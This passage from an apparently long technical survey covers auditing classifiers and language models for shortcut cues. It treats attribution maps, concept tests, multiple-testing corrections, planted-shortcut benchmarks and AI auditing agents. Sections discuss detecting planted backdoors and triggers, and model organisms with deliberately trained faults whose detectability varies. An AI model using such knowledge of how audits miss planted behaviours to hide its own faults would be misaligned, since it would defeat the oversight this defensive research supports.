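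The sizes of the confirmed effects are also uncertain. GPT-4o often removed several patterns in one rewrite, so each figure is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. The test compares a rewrite with an original, so it also has the weakness that Reber and colleagues found. An auditor could address this by having GPT-4o put the pattern back and comparing the two rewrites. A reviewer who checked 100 accepted rewrites found that 94 kept the correct label.

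Ravuru and Srivastava found many words in film reviews that were linked to positive or negative labels, but BERT did not measurably rely on any of the 13 patterns they could test. BERT's answer hardly changed when GPT-4o replaced "terrible" with other negative wording, which makes it less likely that rewriting alone caused the larger changes on the sentence pairs.

The reviews also show how suppressing concept directions can mislead. Erasing the directions for eight of these patterns with LEACE, a method that removes chosen directions from a model's activations, reduced BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erased directions also carried the sentiment information that BERT needs for the task, so the drop does not prove that BERT relied on a shortcut. A rise in worst-group accuracy, as in the tests of gradient probes, would be better evidence.

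### An artifact with no measured effect

Retraining can show whether a correlation in the data creates a shortcut. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) describes such a test on GooseReason-0.7M, a set of 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models to reason. Each correct option is a passage from a real document, and a language model wrote all the wrong ones, so a model trained on the set could learn to choose whichever option looks like human writing.

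Xin first checked whether the difference was detectable. A classifier that used five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, reached an AUC of 0.562 on 315,499 options. Its AUC was 0.584 on mathematics, 0.583 on other science and 0.416 on code. In ten code questions that Xin inspected, every wrong option was the correct code with one small error, so the options differed little in style.

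For the second stage, Xin paraphrased all the options so that right and wrong ones had been through the same process. (Code got only a change of style, since a paraphrase might have repaired the errors.) Xin then trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on original questions and another on paraphrased ones, with 1,000 questions per subject each. The test had 900 questions in three versions:

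| Training data | Original options | All options paraphrased | One original wrong option restored | Difference between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.3% | 21.2% | 19.1% | 2.1 points |
| Paraphrased | 29.9% | 23.3% | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

Xin expected that a model using the artifact would choose the restored option and so show a larger difference. The model trained on original data showed a slightly smaller difference than the other model. Its accuracy also fell by 7.1 points when all the options were paraphrases, which on its own would suggest reliance on the artifact, but the other model's accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

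This is only weak evidence that the artifact is harmless. Both models scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, so they had learned little of anything in 60 training steps. With 900 questions and one training run each, the gap between 2.1 and 2.7 has a margin of error of up to about 5 points. It is also unclear why a model that prefers human writing would choose the restored option, since a language model wrote that too. The design is still useful because it keeps the amount of data equal and tests detection separately from use. But a retraining test can't settle whether an existing model uses a cue, because that model may have been trained on different data or for much longer.

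### Testing many candidates

An open search can produce hundreds of candidate cues, and some will pass a test by chance. Suppose an auditor tests 400 cues, of which the model uses ten. The test confirms a cue the model uses 80% of the time and wrongly confirms an unused one 5% of the time. On average, it will confirm $10 \times 0.80 = 8$ used cues and $390 \times 0.05 = 19.5$ unused ones, so the model uses only $8/27.5 \approx 29\%$ of the confirmed cues.

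The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ candidates. With five p-values of 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the auditor accepts the first three, even though the second exceeds its own limit. A plain 5% threshold would have accepted four.

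The procedure makes real cues harder to detect, unless the auditor collects more data. For the 400 candidates, assuming roughly normal test statistics, the results would be about as follows:

| Procedure | Real cues found | False findings | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold | 8 | 19.5 | 29% |
| 5% threshold, then a second test on new inputs | 6.4 | 1.0 | 87% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 2 | 0.1 | 95% |
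| Benjamini-Hochberg with 2.2 times as many inputs | 8 | 0.4 | 95% |

A second test is a good compromise when inputs are expensive, because only the 27 or so candidates that passed the first test need new inputs. Ravuru and Srivastava used both safeguards when they tested 172 patterns for links to three labels, or 516 pairs. After the correction, only p-values up to 0.00399 counted as significant.

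The correction assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. It also accounts only for chance errors, so if every edited X-ray has the same odd border, the border will affect the second test as well.

### Deciding whether the reliance is justified

Once experiments confirm that a model relies on a cue, its owners should decide whether the reliance is justified, with advice from someone who knows the field. The experiments can't settle this, because the answer depends on the task the owners intend. UNMASK has no such step. It prompts GPT-4o for patterns that aren't essential to the task and treats the confirmed ones as spurious. In a test on toxic online comments, one of these was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 66.8 points, the largest effect of the ten patterns tested. But insults are arguably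 part of what makes a comment toxic. Ravuru and Srivastava accept sentiment words as legitimate in film reviews because they express what the task measures, and the same argument applies here. Removing religious terms lowered the probability by 43.0 points, and most owners would probably reject that cue, since mentioning a religion isn't an insult.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) shows a simple way to collect such judgements. An expert sees an original image next to an edited one and chooses whether to use the edited image for retraining or discard it. An audit needs a little more:

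1. Two reviewers separately look at matched pairs chosen at random, without the model's answers. They say whether each edit is clean and whether the correct answer should change.
2. The auditor then shows them the model's answers, the size of the effect with its interval, the control's result and the number of candidates tested.
3. The auditor adds how often the cue occurs in use and how often the model is wrong when the cue points to the wrong answer.
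4. Each reviewer records "justified", "unjustified" or "disputed", with a reason, before they discuss the case.

Hiding the answers at first matters because people may excuse a cue once they know it helps accuracy. Choosing the pairs at random keeps the auditor from showing only the most striking changes.

If the reviewers still disagree, the record should keep the experimental result separate from the dispute. An entry for the derogatory words might look like this, with the arguments and decisions invented:

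| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reliance | confirmed; average fall of 66.8 points for BERT |
| Weakness of the test | rewrites removed other cues too, so this is an upper limit |
| Case for the cue | insults are part of what moderators mean by "toxic" |
| Case against it | people also use these words in jokes and quotations |
| Status | disputed |
| Rule for now | a moderator checks flagged comments that contain these words |
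| Evidence that could settle it | error rate on comments that quote an insult |
| Responsible person and review date | head of moderation, in three months |

The auditor should count disputed cues separately in the results. This one isn't a false alarm, because BERT does rely on the words, but there is no agreement that relying on them is unjustified.

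## Testing a detection method with planted shortcuts

When an audit finds nothing, the auditor can't tell whether the model is sound or the method is weak. With a planted shortcut, the testers know the right answer beforehand. A test of this kind usually has five steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as the hospital tag, and prepare two versions of the training data that differ only in the cue.
2. Train several models on each version, starting from different random weights.
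3. Insert the cue into test images to check that the first group of models relies on it and the second doesn't.
4. Apply the detection method to all the models.
5. Count how many of the faulty models it flags, and how many of the clean ones.

The clean models matter as much as the faulty ones, because a method that flags 18 of 20 faulty models is of little use if it also flags 17 of 20 clean ones. Bolaños and colleagues included clean classifiers in their audio test. The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts and raised no false alarms. AuditBench has no clean models, since every model in it has a planted behaviour.

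The result also depends on which inputs the testers use. If they supply tagged X-rays, the method only has to confirm a cue they already suspect. An auditor who has never suspected the tag may look only at X-rays without it. Three studies from 2022 examined how much this matters.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps, concept tests and rankings of training images on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a tag, stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class, and trained five models for each condition.

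They compared maps using the structural similarity index $S$, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. Let $E_f(x)$ and $E_n(x)$ be the maps of X-ray $x$ from the faulty and the normal model, $x_c$ the same X-ray with the cue added, and $m_c$ an ideal map that marks only the cue. The measures are:

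- **Known cue**, $S(E_f(x_c), m_c)$. A high value means that the faulty model's map marks the cue when it is present.
- **Unknown cue**, $S(E_f(x), E_n(x))$. A high value means that the two models' maps look alike on X-rays without the cue, so nothing would alert the auditor.
- **False alarm**, $S(E_n(x_c), E_f(x_c))$. A high value means that the two models' maps look alike on X-rays with the cue.
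- **False alarm against the ideal map**, $S(E_n(x_c), m_c)$. A high value means that the map marks the cue even though the normal model doesn't use it.

These are the results for bone age:

| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
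| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known cue | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown cue | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods marked the tag for both the faulty model and the normal one. The gradient map's similarity to the ideal map was 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the normal one, but on the dog photographs the normal model scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. The blurred background was even harder to detect, because the maps barely marked it even when it was in the picture.

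Some of these false alarms may reflect a small but real effect, because adding the cue could still change just under 10% of a normal model's answers, and the tag may have shifted its scores slightly. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) reports something similar for speech. The researchers planted a cough in the training data of an emotion classifier, and their explanations located it with an average AUC of 0.92. A classifier trained without the planted coughs also gave the cough some weight. The researchers considered this reasonable, since that classifier had probably encountered very few coughs in training and a cough may well have changed its scores.

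Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown shortcut to someone who has only untagged X-rays. But three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only weak similarity by their rule of thumb, so the faulty model's maps did look different from the normal model's. An auditor still might not recognise the difference as a fault, because two sound models trained from different starting weights will also produce somewhat different maps. The auditor would need to know how different those usually are.

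Guided backpropagation scored best on the known tag, but its maps looked much the same for both models on untagged X-rays (0.75). This fits earlier research, cited in the same paper, which found that such methods hardly depend on the network's upper layers.

The concept tests had fewer false alarms. A radiologist marked the finger joints, wrist and forearm bones on X-rays, and Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to test how much each one affected the models' predictions. When they didn't include the tag as a concept, the scores for the bones and joints did not differ significantly between the faulty model and the normal one. An auditor who tested only clinically relevant concepts would have had no reason to suspect the tag.

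The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on the model's answer for a test image. If the test image has the tag, the faulty model's ranking has more tagged images near the top. But all the tagged images belong to the pre-puberty class. A common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image, and the faulty model can look better than the normal one by that check.

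### People with and without a warning

Similarity scores can't show whether a person would notice anything, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. They assessed dog-breed classifiers, with one of three kinds of explanation or with the predictions alone. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings:

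| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV users who had been told about possible cues rejected the faulty model. Without that information, people shown any of the three explanations rated it 3, lower than the control group's 4 but not a rejection. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective for people who don't know about the cue.

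The explanations look slightly more useful when the faulty model's ratings are compared with the normal model's. People who had not been told about cues rated the faulty model one point lower than the normal one if they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, so these explanations seem to have helped a little. With TCAV, people who had been told about cues rated both models a point lower than those who had not, so the gap stayed the same. The information may have made them more suspicious in general instead of better at telling the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The influence rankings clearly did worst, since people gave both models a 3 whether or not they had been told about cues.

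A fairer control might be an explanation that looks real but contains no information. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study with such a control. Participants learned to predict the answers of classifiers, including a husky-versus-wolf classifier that had been deliberately biased. The uninformative explanations made their predictions worse. An experiment whose only control was no explanation would miss this kind of harm.

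Explanations can also make people trust a faulty model more. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants used a biased model to help them judge whether eight candidates would pass the bar exam. The researchers varied how much "trust junk" the explanations contained, to see whether it could persuade people that the model was fair and useful. According to the title, it led to unjustified support.

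### Training a classifier to read explanations

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people notice. They first argued that the similarity measures are a poor way to judge explanations, using invented maps for a clean model that tells hearts from ovals by shape and a faulty model that uses a planted stripe. The ideal maps mark the feature each model uses, and the worst maps are pure noise.

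As an alternative, they trained a second classifier to decide from an explanation whether the model being explained was faulty. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and a score of 50% means the explanations gave the classifier no useful information.

| Invented maps | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm | Accuracy of the second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 82.3% |
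| Ideal with noise added | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 70.2% |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 51.2% |

The similarity scores hardly distinguish perfect maps from noise, while the second classifier's accuracy falls to chance. This is a serious objection, but it may not apply fully to the original study. Adebayo and colleagues found that pairs of random images normally score far below 0.1, whereas the noise here scored 0.965. The index depends on the scale of the pixel values, which may explain the difference. At least one measure also worked for another kind of explanation, rankings of training images. The known-cue score fell from 1 to 0 when Cardozo and colleagues replaced the ideal ranking with a random one.

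They then tested real explanations of models that recognise simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the cue. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 clean models. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. On dSprites, a collection of simple two-dimensional shapes, its accuracy was about 71% to 89%, depending on the cue and the kind of explanation. On 3dshapes, which has rendered three-dimensional objects, it was 57% to 100%. Each decision used a single explanation, so combining several for the same model might improve accuracy.

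On 3dshapes, the second classifier identified faulty models with at least 98% accuracy even from attribution maps of images that neither contained the cue nor belonged to its class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would alert a person.

This shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but not that an auditor can find an unknown cue. The second classifier learned from 70 models with the same planted cue as its test models. An auditor who could build 70 such models would already know the cue, and could simply insert it into images and measure the effect. A better test of open search would be to train the second classifier on models with squares and stripes, then test it on models with noise.

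The second classifier may also have detected something other than reliance on the cue. Only the faulty models trained on altered images, which could have changed the networks in other ways. Cardozo and colleagues could not clearly explain why concept-based explanations differed on unrelated images. One way to check would be to train a third group of models on images where the cue appears equally often in every class. The cue would then be present in training but wouldn't help predict the class.

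### Comparing a model with 12 references

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a method closer to an open search, which needs only a set of normal models and no examples of faulty ones. They trained 12 reference models on ImageNet with different random seeds, then checked whether the explanations of 24 anomalous models stood out. All the models had the same network design.

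For an input $x$, let $z$ be the suspect model's explanation and $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ those of the $n$ references. The anomaly score is

$$A(x) = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{i}\; d(z, z_i)}{\operatorname{mean}_{i<j}\; d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $d$ measures how different two explanations look to a person, as estimated by another neural network. The top is the suspect's average distance from the references, and the bottom is the references' average distance from one another. As an invented example, if the suspect's average distance is 0.26 and that between references is 0.20, the score is 1.3.

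Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 ordinary test images. They counted a model as detected if its average was higher than the average of each of the 12 reference models.

They tested integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three other methods. Grad-CAM highlights large regions that matter to the network's last convolutional layer, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the one from guided backpropagation. Caricatures are generated images that exaggerate what a layer responds to in the input. The table shows how many models each method detected:

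| Fault (number of models) | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on images with altered textures (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to resist adversarial attacks (6) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Planted backdoor (6) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number printed on training images (4) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
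| Trained on blurred faces (1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One class missing from training (3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The methods detected nearly all the models in the first three rows. But most of those models also did noticeably worse on ordinary test images, so a simple accuracy check would have revealed a problem. Each method detected between four and seven of the 14 models in the other rows.

The models with printed class numbers are the closest match to the hospital tag. Denain and Steinhardt printed the number in the bottom right corner of 10% to 100% of the training images. Integrated gradients detected all four of these models from images without a number, which is good evidence that an explanation can reveal a shortcut even when the cue is absent. However, an auditor would learn from the score only that the model is unusual, and would still have to find the printed number.

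The same method detected only one of the six backdoored models. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when an image contains a hidden trigger, and none of the 50 test images had one. In a second experiment, Denain and Steinhardt mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that contained the trigger, and checked whether the anomaly score was higher for the images with the trigger. For integrated gradients, the AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all six models. The method is therefore very good at picking out images with the trigger, but poor at revealing the backdoor when no such images are supplied.

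Supplying the cue did not always help. For models with printed numbers, Grad-CAM's AUC was between 0.53 and 0.55, close to guessing, even on images with a number. The results also depended on which network measured the distance $d$. Guided backpropagation detected four of the six backdoored models with the network used in the main results, one with a second network, and five with a third.

#### The false-alarm rate

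Requiring a score above all 12 references sounds strict, but some sound models will also exceed it. Suppose the suspect is a thirteenth normal model, trained in the same way as the references. If the 13 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, each model has the same chance of scoring highest. The probability that the new model does so is

$$\frac{1}{12+1} \approx 7.7\%.$$

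The false-alarm rate falls to 5% with 19 references and to 1% with 99. An auditor who tried all five methods and acted on any alarm could have a false-alarm rate of up to $5/13 \approx 38\%$.

However, the scores may not be exchangeable. If the formula is applied literally to a reference model, the 12 distances it averages include the model's distance from itself, which is zero. This lowers the references' average score to $11/12 \approx 0.92$, while a new normal model would average about 1. The false-alarm rate would then be higher than 1 in 13, and possibly much higher if the references' scores are close together. To avoid this, an auditor can compare each of the 13 models with the other 12.

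Denain and Steinhardt describe their tests as easy to pass because the normal models they use for reference differ only in random seed. Models used in practice also differ in design and training data, so normal models would vary more and a faulty one would be harder to spot. They add that half of their backdoors involved 30% to 50% of the training data, which makes them less stealthy than real ones. A method that fails these tests is therefore unlikely to do better in practice, though it might still fail in practice after passing them.

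### Newer explanations and AI agents

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) repeats the basic experiment on a small scale and gets a more encouraging result for unknown cues. A model trained on images with a marker in one corner was 98% accurate on images with the marker and 63% accurate on images without it. On images with the marker, gradient maps peaked in that corner 96% of the time and Grad-CAM maps 100% of the time. On images without the marker, the rates were still 56% and 92%. Maps for a model trained without the marker rarely peaked there.

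An auditor might notice a bright spot in an empty corner without knowing the cue. This may also be why integrated gradients detected the models whose shortcut was a printed class number, since the number always appeared in the same corner. A tag that moves around would probably leave less of a trace on clean images. The textbook's result comes from one model of each kind, and the scoring covered only the corner where the marker had been.

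Other new methods are still tested on images that contain the planted cue. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks for the training images that contributed most to a wrong answer and marks the pixels responsible. To test this method, the researchers put a coloured patch on some of the dogs in the training data, then showed the network ships with the same patch. An auditor who had not thought of the patch would have no patched ships to examine.

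According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise when data are scarce or corrupted and the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on data unlike their training data.

An AI agent can choose its own inputs instead of relying on the ones it is given. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built one called SAIA, using Claude Sonnet 3.5. SAIA works like this:

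1. It proposes a feature that the model might rely on, then generates or edits images to test the idea.
2. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right.
3. The model under audit scores the resulting images.
4. If the high and low groups are not far enough apart, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

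The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models with 18 types of planted shortcuts. One bird detector, for example, responded more strongly to birds on beaches. When models relied strongly on their shortcuts, a language model judged SAIA's conclusions closer to the truth than those of simpler methods about 60% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference. SAIA did worse when the shortcut involved a cue that is rare in real data, as with an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. The researchers suggest that the expectations of SAIA's language model limit which ideas it considers.

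Ten further models each relied on two cues. SAIA found both cues in 80% of cases when the model needed both at once, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. With only five models of each type, these percentages are rough. The second type is important for auditors because a model with one known shortcut may well have another.

All 130 models had a planted shortcut, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The shortcuts were also programmed rather than learned in training. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when the chosen feature was missing. SAIA uses only inputs and scores, so this shouldn't much affect how it works, but a learned shortcut may be less consistent than a programmed one. SAIA also found shortcuts in ordinary models, such as CLIP recognising teachers partly by their classrooms.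 SAIA's underlying language model is old by 2026 standards, so an agent built on a newer one might do better.

These newer tests don't repeat the comparison between people who know about possible cues and people who don't. An AI agent would suit that comparison well, because researchers can run the same agent many times with and without information about the cues, whereas a person can't forget a cue they have heard about.

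### How planted cues differ from natural ones

A planted hospital tag is usually on every image of one class and on no others. Natural cues are less regular. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) lists plasters near harmless skin lesions, rulers beside malignant ones, and pacemakers in X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. These objects vary in shape and position and also appear in other classes. Some have a real connection with the diagnosis, since a patient with a heart condition is more likely to have a pacemaker.

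Researchers also choose models that make the test clear. Adebayo and colleagues left out models with intermediate spurious scores, so their results don't show whether the methods would detect a natural shortcut that changes, say, 30% of answers.

Most of these differences make planted cues easier to find, so a method's failure to find a planted cue is usually stronger evidence than its success. But researchers can make a planted cue as subtle as they like, and a faint blur across the background may be harder to see than many natural cues.

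In language models, how researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained the same kinds of behaviour into models by different methods and measured how easily interpretability tools could find them. (A *model organism* is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault so that they can study it.) The results depended strongly on the training objective, the behaviour, the type of model and how the researchers generated the training data. Large differences remained even when the models showed the behaviour equally strongly. The behaviour was often harder to find when the training was more realistic or when the model learned it from another model's outputs.

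A detection method can therefore score very differently on two models that have the same fault to the same degree. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues recommend making such models more realistic by mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares models that show a planted behaviour about equally often but differ greatly in how well they hold a conversation. A tool might succeed on a damaged model because of the damage. The researchers therefore recommend checking a model's general abilities and the naturalness of its replies as well as the planted behaviour. Models' scores on these checks also correlated with how often auditors succeeded.

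One remedy is to test a method on both natural and planted cues, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* does with four medical datasets. Natural cues show whether the method works on realistic material, but they can't provide a reliable miss rate because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers can use the planted cues to measure how often the method misses one.

Even when the planted cue is realistic, faulty models may make up a larger share of the test than of the models an auditor examines. Cardozo and colleagues used equal numbers of faulty and clean models. Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 models have the fault, and that a method correctly classifies 80% of faulty models and 80% of clean ones. It will flag 40 of the faulty models and 190 of the 950 clean ones, so only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, will be correct.

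## Comparing coverage and cost, and choosing a sequence of checks

Tests with planted shortcuts usually measure one method at a time, but an auditor has limited time to divide among several. This table compares the main methods, and the last column lists what someone has to supply or pay for.

| Method | Needed beforehand | Access | Takes for granted | Cannot see | Who reads the output | Main costs |
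|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a cue | the cue | inputs and answers | the added cue looks real | cues not on the list | auditor | expert time for the list; a few hundred edits |
| Matched groups | the variable and its value in each case | inputs and answers | matched cases are equally hard | unrecorded variables | auditor | good records; enough cases to match |
| TCAV, SemanticLens | concepts, as examples or words | internals | the examples isolate the concept | most concepts that nobody supplied | auditor, then specialist | example images |
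| OSCAR | an attribute, but not where it shows | internals, training data | aligned images; a sound reference model | unrecorded attributes | specialist | attribute labels; two more networks |
| SpRAy | no named cue | internals | maps reflect what the model uses | rare cues; cues with no consistent pattern | specialist | one map per image; long inspection |
| Slice discovery | class labels | inputs and answers | the data contain counterexamples | cues that cause no errors | auditor and specialist | labelled data; dozens to thousands of groups to read |
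| BEE | class names | training data, foundation model | captions mention the cue | cues that captions leave out | auditor | captions; training one layer |
| Gradient probes | class labels | internals | errors reveal missing or misleading cues | cues that cause no errors | specialist | labelled data with errors |
| Concept circuits | images in which the shortcut is rare | weights | legitimate evidence is common | shortcuts that work through attention | specialist | training a transcoder |
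| Reference models | normal models or an earlier version | internals or replies | the reference lacks the fault | faults that both share | auditor | 12 extra networks in Denain and Steinhardt's test |
| Auditing agent | no named behaviour | chat; weights for some tools | the behaviour appears in the samples | rare triggers | auditor, who tests each guess | 25,000 tokens per run in AuditBench, plus tool output |
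| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | the behaviour, but not its trigger | weights | an existing behaviour needs less training | behaviours that nobody names | auditor | examples; 14 to 89 minutes per training run in one experiment |

The table gives no figures for expert hours, but an auditor can estimate them by timing a small pilot. Suppose a specialist needs two minutes to judge one description of a possible error group. In the object-detector test, GH-ESD returned 102 descriptions, which would take 3.4 hours to judge. HiBug2 returned 3,666, which would take 122 hours. HiBug2 returned more relevant descriptions in total, but the specialist would spend about 5.6 minutes for each relevant one, compared with 2.7 minutes for GH-ESD.

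### Cues that people can neither list nor see

A camera's lens, sensor and software leave faint traces in a photograph. People rarely notice these traces, so they are unlikely to include them on a list of cues, and may see nothing odd even when they inspect the right images.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for these traces in 47 vision encoders (networks, such as the one in CLIP, that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use). They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with a record of the camera and its settings. They trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from each encoder's output, and tested it on work by photographers who were not in the training data. They covered the middle 95% of each image so that the classifier would not rely on the subject of the photograph.

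With nine manufacturers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained on images and captions together, and more than 30% of the time with some.

In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues examined where this sensitivity comes from. They suspected that camera and file settings correlate with the subjects of photographs. Pictures of football, for instance, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

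The correlation between JPEG compression settings and labels in ImageNet, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, was 0.047 for the usual version with 1,000 labels and 0.067 for a larger version. Networks trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression, but the two versions also differ in other ways.

Stojnić and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They saved each training image using its class's setting with probability $p$, and a random setting otherwise. They trained a separate network for each value of $p$.

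To measure whether compression affected a network's answers, they classified each test image by finding the most similar training images. In one condition, training images of the correct class shared the test image's compression setting and the others didn't. In the other condition, they reversed this. The *distraction* is the difference in accuracy,

$$\Delta = |A_{\text{correct class shares}} - A_{\text{other classes share}}|,$$

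which is zero if compression makes no difference.

Distraction rose with $p$. When $p$ was high, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same planted pattern, so testing on a held-out set split from the training data would have made the shortcut look like an improvement. The camera's manufacturer and aperture also became easier to predict from the networks' outputs, though nobody had planted a link with either.

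Stojnić and colleagues found a similar pattern with real camera settings. They trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images, in which the Cramér's V between camera settings and topics was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396. Training on the set with the strongest correlation consistently produced the most distraction.

They also tried two remedies on a network trained on ordinary ImageNet. One varied the colours of the training images, blurred some and turned some grey. The other added a layer after training that made compression settings harder to predict from the network's output.

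| Measure | Ordinary network | Altered training images | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting compression (chance is 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Distraction from compression, in points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction from camera type, in points | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy at recognising objects | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The added layer used only compression labels, but it also reduced the camera's influence on the model. Developers who work on one invisible cue they can control may therefore also weaken some related cues they haven't identified.

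The effect is small in ordinary photographs. The ordinary network lost only 2.7 points in the compression test, which is close to a worst case because it arranges the settings separately for every test image. The effect could be much larger in hospital data. Badgeley and colleagues found that a network can recognise the scanner from the X-rays, and if a children's clinic has its own scanner, the scanner may predict the age class almost perfectly.

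An auditor can add such cues to the list by reading the files' metadata instead of looking at the images. Saving the same X-ray with different compression shows whether compression changes the model's answer, and comparing matched groups from different scanners can show whether the scanner does. If nobody recorded the setting, testing on another hospital's data may reveal a problem without showing its cause. Whether the model is justified in relying on a cue still depends on the task. For example, Stojnić and colleagues found that networks more sensitive to these traces were better at detecting AI-generated images.

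### How much the two routes find together

In an invented example, a model has 20 shortcuts, and 8 of them are on the auditor's list. List tests detect 95% of the listed shortcuts, and an open search detects 40% of all 20. The list tests find $8 \times 0.95 = 7.6$ shortcuts on average, and the search finds $20 \times 0.40 = 8$.

If the two routes miss shortcuts independently, a listed shortcut escapes both with probability $0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.03$. Together they find

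$$8 \times 0.97 + 12 \times 0.40 = 12.56,$$

or about 12.6.

They may not be independent. A faint cue that the model uses only slightly is hard to detect by any method. But this matters little for the total, because the list tests miss only 0.4 of the listed shortcuts on average. It matters much more whether the search is equally good at finding listed and unlisted shortcuts:

| What the search tends to find | Listed shortcuts found by search (of 8) | Unlisted shortcuts found by search (of 12) | Total from both routes |
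|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly familiar cues | 6 | 2 | 9.9 |
| Both kinds equally | 3.2 | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| Mostly unfamiliar cues | 2 | 6 | 13.7 |

The search finds 8 shortcuts in every row. The outcome in the top row is a real risk, because people recognise cues they already know, and language models tend to propose familiar ones. An auditor can reduce the overlap by removing cues already on the list from the search results before a specialist reads them.

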